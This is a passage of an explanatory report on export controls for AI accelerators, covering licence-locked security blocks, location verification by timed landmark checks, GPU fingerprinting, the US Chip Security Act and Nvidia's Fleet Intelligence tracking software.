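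The random numbers have 128 bits. If one ever repeated, an owner could reuse the old licence, even one issued for another chip with the same public key. The paper puts the number of past licences at 36 trillion, but its own factors give a tenth of that:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 365 days × 5 years = 3.65 trillion

The larger figure would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. The error doesn't matter, because the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵ with the larger figure and 1 in 10²⁶ with the smaller.

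A weak random-number generator would matter much more, because an attacker who could make it repeat its output would need only one old licence. The paper suggests combining several sources of randomness, and building some blocks with an antifuse counter instead of a random-number generator. A counter for daily licences over five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. But the voltage for burning them comes from outside the block, and an attacker might cut it off.

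### A lock without cryptography

Some blocks could work without cryptography, in case somebody finds a way to break it. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits, and the authority would keep a copy. The block would choose 50 positions at random, and the licence would be the correct bits at those positions.

Every licence reveals some of the secret. The paper allows for about 100 licences over five years, which could expose up to 5,000 bits, or half. A new request would then contain about 25 bits that the owner already knows and 25 that the owner has to guess. At one guess per second, trying every combination takes

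2²⁵ seconds ≈ 388 days

This is the paper's figure of about a year. Finding the right combination would take half that on average, since it is equally likely to come early or late.

The estimate also assumes that the owner keeps guessing at the same request. If each guess came with a new request, the owner would sometimes get one with many known bits. Each bit is then right with probability 0.75, because the owner knows half the bits and guesses half of the others correctly. The average time becomes

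1 / 0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or about three weeks

If generating each request took another second, the average time would be six weeks. But random requests often cover the same bits, so 100 of them would typically expose only 39% of the secret. The average would then rise to a little over two years at one second per guess.

A margin that varies from weeks to years is too small, but it is easy to increase. Using 100 bits per request and 20,000 secret bits raises the three weeks to about 100,000 years.

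### Faults, ion beams and stolen keys

An attacker who used faults to make blocks accept false licences would have to succeed thousands of times. Suppose each attempt takes a second and one in 775 works, which is the success rate on AMD's Zen 3. Unlocking 10,000 blocks one by one would take about 90 days. If a licence lasted a day, the attacker would get one day's use before having to start again.

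A disturbance in the shared power supply might open many blocks at once and shorten this considerably. The paper proposes varying the timing from block to block and adding detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a glitch. Designers would also have to protect the allowance counter, because a fault that changed it to a huge number would open the block permanently. The paper suggests using several counters per block.

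Editing the circuit with an ion beam could also produce a permanent result. The paper points out that the wiring in advanced chips is finer than most such machines can resolve, and proposes placing the lock's transistors right next to those that do useful work. If 999 edits in 1,000 left the chip undamaged, the chance of surviving 10,000 edits would be

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about one chip in 22,000

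An attacker may not need to disable every block. The paper describes disabling the majority, and about one chip in 150 would survive 5,000 edits. A chip that only partly works might also be useful, so every route through the chip has to pass through several blocks.

The design is meant to protect 10,000 or more chips against a secret project with $1 billion to spend, which is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. If freeing a chip were worth $30,000, the project would have to free more than 33,000 chips to recover $1 billion, even if applying the attack cost nothing.

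Stealing a key from the chip is pointless in the main design, since the chip holds only a public key. But anyone who has the authority's private key can sign unlimited licences for every chip that accepts its signatures, without touching the hardware.

### What the blocks have in common

Thousands of blocks don't help against a failure that affects them all at once, and the clearest example is theft of the authority's signing key. The paper recommends keeping the key in hardware security modules, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. In the firmware version, a regulator could replace a stolen key with an update. If the key is built into the wiring, it can't be replaced, and the thief could sign licences for every chip in the batch permanently.

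The signing key would also be in constant use. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second. That would require a large computing service, which is harder to guard than a key in a vault.

A flaw in the shared design would be just as serious. If the signature checker wrongly accepted a certain kind of false licence, the same file would open all 10,000 blocks. The paper therefore suggests mixing designs with different algorithms, including some that quantum computers can't break. One type would use AES-256, a cipher that requires the block and the authority to hold the same secret key. The paper gives the size of that circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process, which can't be right because that area holds only a few dozen gates. A realistic circuit would probably be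 about as large as the signature checker.

Secret keys also bring back the risk of theft. A million chips with 10,000 such blocks each would need a key list of about 320 gigabytes, and anyone who copied it could unlock every chip.

The factory is the third point of failure. Someone who altered the design files could add a hidden command that refills every allowance, or one that shuts down paying customers' chips. The paper proposes auditing the final design and, like the flexHEG proposal, taking apart a random sample of finished chips. Using several block designs would make sabotage by one design team less dangerous, but the same factory would still make all of them.

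### Sabotage through the authority

An authority that can withhold licences can stop every chip that depends on it. It might do so for political reasons or because somebody had hacked it, and if it lost every copy of its key, the chips would stop permanently. As with flexHEG's updates, requiring more signatures means that fewer parties are needed to block a licence, but the chips would stop much sooner than if an update were blocked, perhaps within days.

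In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia rejects built-in controls that could disable its GPUs remotely, which it describes as hard-coded and single-point. Nvidia published the post in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 newspaper column, Sharma found no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

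Governments have used similar power over AI services, though. In mid-2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't separate American users from foreign ones, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. Countries that import chips have good reason to expect a licensing authority to receive similar orders.

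Petrie's designs partly address this concern. Nobody can send a licensed chip a command to stop, so a hacker who broke into the network for an hour couldn't shut anything down. Licences that last several days would give engineers time to repair a broken connection, and owners could use satellite links or carry the licence files by hand.

But longer licences don't help after a power cut, because the blocks lose their allowances. A site with 100,000 accelerators would need a billion signatures before it could work at full capacity again. At its normal rate, the authority would take more than an hour to produce them, even if it served no other site. If the power cut had also damaged the site's network, the accelerators would stay idle until someone delivered the licences another way. A protected battery for the counters would reduce this risk, but a thief could then use a stolen chip's remaining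 allowance.

The random numbers are also a security problem for a site that wants to keep its data inside. The paper estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes at a time, but 10,000 numbers of 128 bits take up 160 kilobytes. At two licences a day, 100,000 chips would therefore send out 32 gigabytes of random data daily. Encrypted data looks the same as random data, so a thief could replace some of the numbers with encrypted pieces of an AI model. The chips whose numbers were replaced wouldn't get valid licences, which would expose a large theft but perhaps not a slow one.

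### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. A RAND proposal that Ansari describes would reduce it to 1% of its normal performance. This might keep essential services running after a failure at the licensing authority, and a smuggler with 100,000 chips would have the computing power of only 1,000.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, criticise full shutdown as a single point of failure that also disrupts harmless work. They and their colleagues at Princeton simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting the shared cache, a store of recently used data, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading by up to 80%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had a similar effect on writing answers. These restrictions need very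 little extra circuitry, under about 10,000 one-bit storage cells.

An 80% cut in performance is much too mild against smuggling, since 100,000 smuggled chips would still do the work of 20,000. The simulations covered running models, not training them. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip, and that a detector or a trusted authority sends the signal to slow down. Whoever holds the chip could block an outside signal, so a regulator should preferably make the slowdown start when a licence expires.

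### Licences already on sale

Server makers have sold similar licences for years. Intel offered extra features on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors for a one-time fee or on a pay-per-use basis. The buyer requested a key for a particular processor and installed it through the server's management software, as Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes. According to Intel's technical documentation, the processor kept a usage counter for each feature and could sign a report on its licences and counters.

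IBM's version is closer to a usage allowance. Customers buy "days of usage" and load them onto servers with activation codes, according to *Elastic Capacity on Demand* (Robinson, 2020). IBM's *Utility Capacity on Demand enablement code* describes another code that is valid for 365 days of powered-on time. The system displays warnings during the last 30 days.

These products show that manufacturers can build meters and licences into servers and manage them for paying customers, but not that the locks would withstand an owner who attacked them with laboratory equipment. The licences also cover only extra capacity, so a server without one still works.

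Intel seems to have abandoned its scheme. It archived the project's public files in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 lacks the feature, and suggests that Intel dropped it because it was unpopular. A licence that could stop the whole chip would probably be even less popular with buyers, so a manufacturer is unlikely to add one unless a government requires it or allows extra exports in return.

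### No working prototype yet

No one appears to have built a chip with Petrie's security blocks. In April 2026, Ansari gave hardware off-switches the same low readiness rating as flexHEG. Three months later, Ma and Forzani described most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. A small test chip with a few hundred blocks could at least show how large the blocks are and how well they resist faults.

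A full accelerator would take much longer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) warns that hardware security features take years and that customers have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip's architecture. Petrie's 2024 paper estimates two to four years for a hardware version of licensing.

Petrie proposed starting with firmware and switching to hardware later, using the same approval process and licence format. The approval process could stay the same, but the 2025 design would need a new signing service because its security blocks need thousands of licences per chip, while the firmware version needs one.

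## Location checks and the US Chip Security Act

No government yet requires chips to stop working without a licence, though such chips would be of little use to smugglers. The United States is closer to requiring a milder measure, a way for officials to check whether an exported accelerator is still where it should be. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. One method the Act would allow for checking location is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

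### How a delay limits the distance

Satellite navigation works badly for checking a chip's location because GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed instead timing the chip's responses to "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers at known places around the world.

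1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the messages could have travelled in that time.

If T is the total time, p the time the chip needs to sign and v the speed of the signal, the distance d is at most

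d ≤ v·(T − p) / 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's signed answer after 5 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond for signing. The chip is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip.

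An owner can make a chip look more distant by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer, because no message travels faster than light. Radio waves in air are about 50% faster than light in fibre, so to be safe, a server would assume a speed of 300 kilometres per millisecond and set the limit at 600 kilometres. Cables also take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so even a chip that answers immediately usually looks further away than it is. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

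Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the best accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), a figure it attributes to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in.

The landmark servers would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. $12.5 million is the price of about 420 accelerators at $30,000 each. A demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google, so the system might not need its own.

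### What an official learns from a missing answer

As with any attestation, the owner can avoid a location check by disconnecting the chip. A disconnected chip in China will keep computing, and the official will know only that a chip registered in Malaysia has stopped responding, so someone has to check in person whether it is still there.

For this reason, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen recommend in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) that timed checks be combined with physical inspections, which they find more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to post chips back for examination. They expect location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warn that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

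The main benefit of location checks is probably speed. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers often buy through a shell company in a third country, which relabels the chips, ships them on and then disappears. If such a company received 1,000 GPUs a month and forwarded them all to China, a yearly inspection might come after 12,000 had gone. With weekly location checks, officials could notice that the first 1,000 were not responding and stop the next shipment.

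Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and all of them will pass the check. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on this kind of remote access in November 2026.

### A decoy with a stolen key

Location checks work only if the signing key stays inside the chip. Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU from Malaysia to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in its place. Without the key, that computer has to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which adds a detectable delay of about 26 milliseconds. But if the smuggler has copied the key onto the computer, it can sign immediately, and the check will wrongly show that the GPU is still in Malaysia.

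The timing therefore stops a smuggler from relaying messages to a distant chip, one of the attacks that Nvidia's engineers list as unsolved, but it doesn't protect against a copied key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access might extract the key using an ion beam or a laser microscope. Nvidia doesn't claim to stop such attacks.

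Such an attack would be expensive to use on a large scale. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 GPUs would have to extract 1,000 keys without breaking the chips, since there is no reason to hide the location of a chip that no longer works. An attack that read the keys through a flaw in the start-up code, as on AMD's security processor, would be a much bigger problem because it would leave the chips intact.

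### Recognising a GPU without a key

Tee and Happel (who works at the enclosure start-up TamperSec) want to identify each GPU by its manufacturing differences instead, so there would be no key to steal. Their test program runs on all of a GPU's main computing units at once. Each unit repeatedly reads a shared counter and adds one to it, so the values it reads depend on the order in which the units reach the counter. Slight physical differences between chips affect that order, so the list of values serves as a fingerprint.

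A single fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so the program takes a starting number, or seed, that determines when each unit joins in. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record a GPU's fingerprints for many secret seeds before selling it. A landmark server would later send one of those seeds, time the answer and compare the returned fingerprint with the recorded one.

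Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running the program ten times per seed on each GPU, with two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and matched the other two against it. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, though with so few GPUs the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

Timing is a much harder problem. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, compared with the few milliseconds a signal needs to cross a country. If an owner made the program just 1% faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a distance of

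200 × 29 / 2 = 2,900 km

That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. To match the 32-kilometre accuracy of the best signature checks, the server's estimate of the running time would have to be accurate to within 0.32 milliseconds, or about one part in 9,000. Tee and Happel recognise the danger of a faster program but report no measurements of how much the running time varies or how far an attacker could shorten it.

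Using a fast signature for the timing and a slow fingerprint for the identity wouldn't solve the problem either, because a decoy with a stolen key could sign the timed request itself and forward the fingerprint request to Shenzhen. The fingerprint therefore has to be fast as well as distinctive. A program that took 10 milliseconds would limit the effect of a 1% speed-up to 10 kilometres, but it would presumably collect far fewer values to compare.

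Preparing the records would take time too. Weekly checks for five years need 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would have to run each GPU for

260 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 1.7 hours

Daily checks would need almost 12 hours. GPUs already in customers' hands would have to go through the same process under supervision.

It is also unclear whether fingerprints remain distinctive among a million GPUs, or whether they survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature. An attacker might learn to simulate a particular GPU. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different test programs, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones could still be caught by a new one. For now, the key remains the more practical choice despite its weaknesses.

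### From a tracking bill to a choice of methods

According to Reuters, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, wanted a new law in 2025 to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act kept only the tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version on 8 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties, including Foster, introduced the House version a week later.

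In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups urged the House to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill that month anyway, by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

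In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered another version as an amendment to the defence bill. The sponsors gave up a lot between the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to detect diversion |
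| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger protections | Due in one year; covers ways to alter how smuggled chips work | Due in two years; no longer mentions this |
| Stronger protections that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The law doesn't direct Commerce to require them |

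The June text lists three acceptable methods: regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed checks by a landmark server. Commerce may also accept other methods, and can set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It could therefore carry out the law without using landmark servers at all.

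The rule would cover exports and re-exports of AI chips for data centres, and transfers of them within a foreign country. It wouldn't cover chips that are already abroad and stay with their owner. The law wouldn't authorise Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks, and Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. Commerce would also have to consider easier export rules for countries that buy chips with these protections, which might give honest buyers a reason to cooperate.

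Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises describing inspections as "periodic". A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill its racks, so visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the delays before the requirements take effect. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first requirement could arrive as late as December 2027, and stronger ones around the end of 2030.

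On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include the Act in the defence bill. Eastland reported this for Bloomberg and, citing people familiar with the talks, described the changes to the Act as minimal. As of 5 December the Act isn't law. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the final text may differ from the June version.

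### Locating a smuggled chip without stopping it

The Act would help officials find out that a chip had left its approved location, but wouldn't give them a way to turn it off. The June text states that nothing in the law directs Commerce to require features that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting where a chip works), but it doesn't prohibit kill switches.

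Officials would have to rely on prosecuting the exporter, refusing further licences or asking the other country to seize the chips. These measures may deter a cloud company that wants to buy the next generation of GPUs, but they hardly affect a shell company that has already closed, and American officials can't seize chips from a data centre in China.

According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require licences for operating advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before going online. This would revive the part of his plan that the Chip Security Act left out, and could use a protocol like Petrie's. His party will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the bill's chances. But industry groups opposed even the Chip Security Act, and would probably oppose licences more strongly.

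### Nvidia moves from refusal to a requirement

In August 2025, while Congress was considering the bill and China was asking about hidden controls, Nvidia published a statement that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The bill didn't require any way to disable chips or access them secretly, but the statement left the impression that Nvidia opposed the whole idea.

Four months later the company announced the software it now calls Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves to monitor the use, temperature, power consumption and errors of their GPUs. An Nvidia official said it could also estimate a GPU's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported. The company stressed that the software only monitors GPUs and can't disable them.

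Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia's trade association publicly doubted something that the member most important to this bill thought it could do.

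On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified publicly in the Senate about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer in Singapore, was under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling.

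The requirement is a real change, but its effect is hard to judge. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia could, however, stop selling to them. Some customers may agree readily. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia said his firm would gladly promise to install the software if this helped get GPUs approved.

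The software also runs on the customer's server, where the customer can alter or remove it. Its reports would be much harder to forge if the GPU signed them. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses such signatures (attestation) only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although Hopper GPUs can sign reports too. With Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, officials would apparently have to trust data that the owner could have changed.

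Nvidia has a conflict of interest in running the landmark servers, because it loses a customer whenever the servers expose a smuggler. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the government run them instead. It also wants one organisation to keep track of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Otherwise each seller can say that the chip was in the right place when they sold it.

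### Is a location check a backdoor?

In 2025, China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator later questioned whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied that such access exists and said it would never build it.

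Supporters of the Act reply that a location check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server uses the reply to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took. This gives the server no access to the customer's data and no control over the chip. A buyer can record the messages and confirm that nothing else is sent with them.

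This is a good answer for a simple timed check, but a weaker one for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia figures on how heavily each GPU is working. A foreign government's rival might learn from these figures when a large training run started and how long it lasted. The part of the software that runs on the server is open source, so customers can inspect what it collects, but they can't inspect the GPU's closed firmware in the same way. Nvidia's signature is their only assurance about what the next update contains.

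China also had some reason to expect more than tracking. Foster had spoken publicly about preventing unlicensed chips from starting, and the first version of the Act required a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. The June version drops that study, but Commerce would still look for stronger protections every year for several years. A buyer in Beijing may reasonably worry that an update in 2029 could add other functions to a chip that only reports its location today.

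Some opponents worry more about lost sales than about spying. Foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which would leave the United States with less influence over AI hardware. Transformer pointed out in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity. While that remains true, most buyers will probably accept a location check if the alternative is no Nvidia chips.

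### The security case against remote control

Nvidia objects to kill switches because anyone who learned how to operate one could use it. According to 3DTested, David Reber, its chief security officer, compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s designed to let the government decrypt the messages it protected. Hospital scanners and air-traffic systems use Nvidia's GPUs, so a stolen shutdown command could do much more harm than the smuggling it was meant to prevent.

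The argument is strong against a secret "off" command, but the Chip Security Act doesn't require one. An attacker who takes over a landmark server can't use it to stop a GPU, but can make it report false locations, which might delay a shipment or send inspectors to the wrong building.

The objection applies more strongly to Foster's licences. If they worked like Petrie's, a hacker would have no "off" command to send, but an attack on the licensing service could still leave chips idle. A law could limit the harm by exempting hospitals and air-traffic control.

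Nvidia's customers already depend on a single company's key. Anyone who stole the key that signs GPU firmware could produce an update that disabled every GPU it was installed on. Owners can protect themselves by waiting before they update, but they could not wait if their chips needed a new licence every few days.
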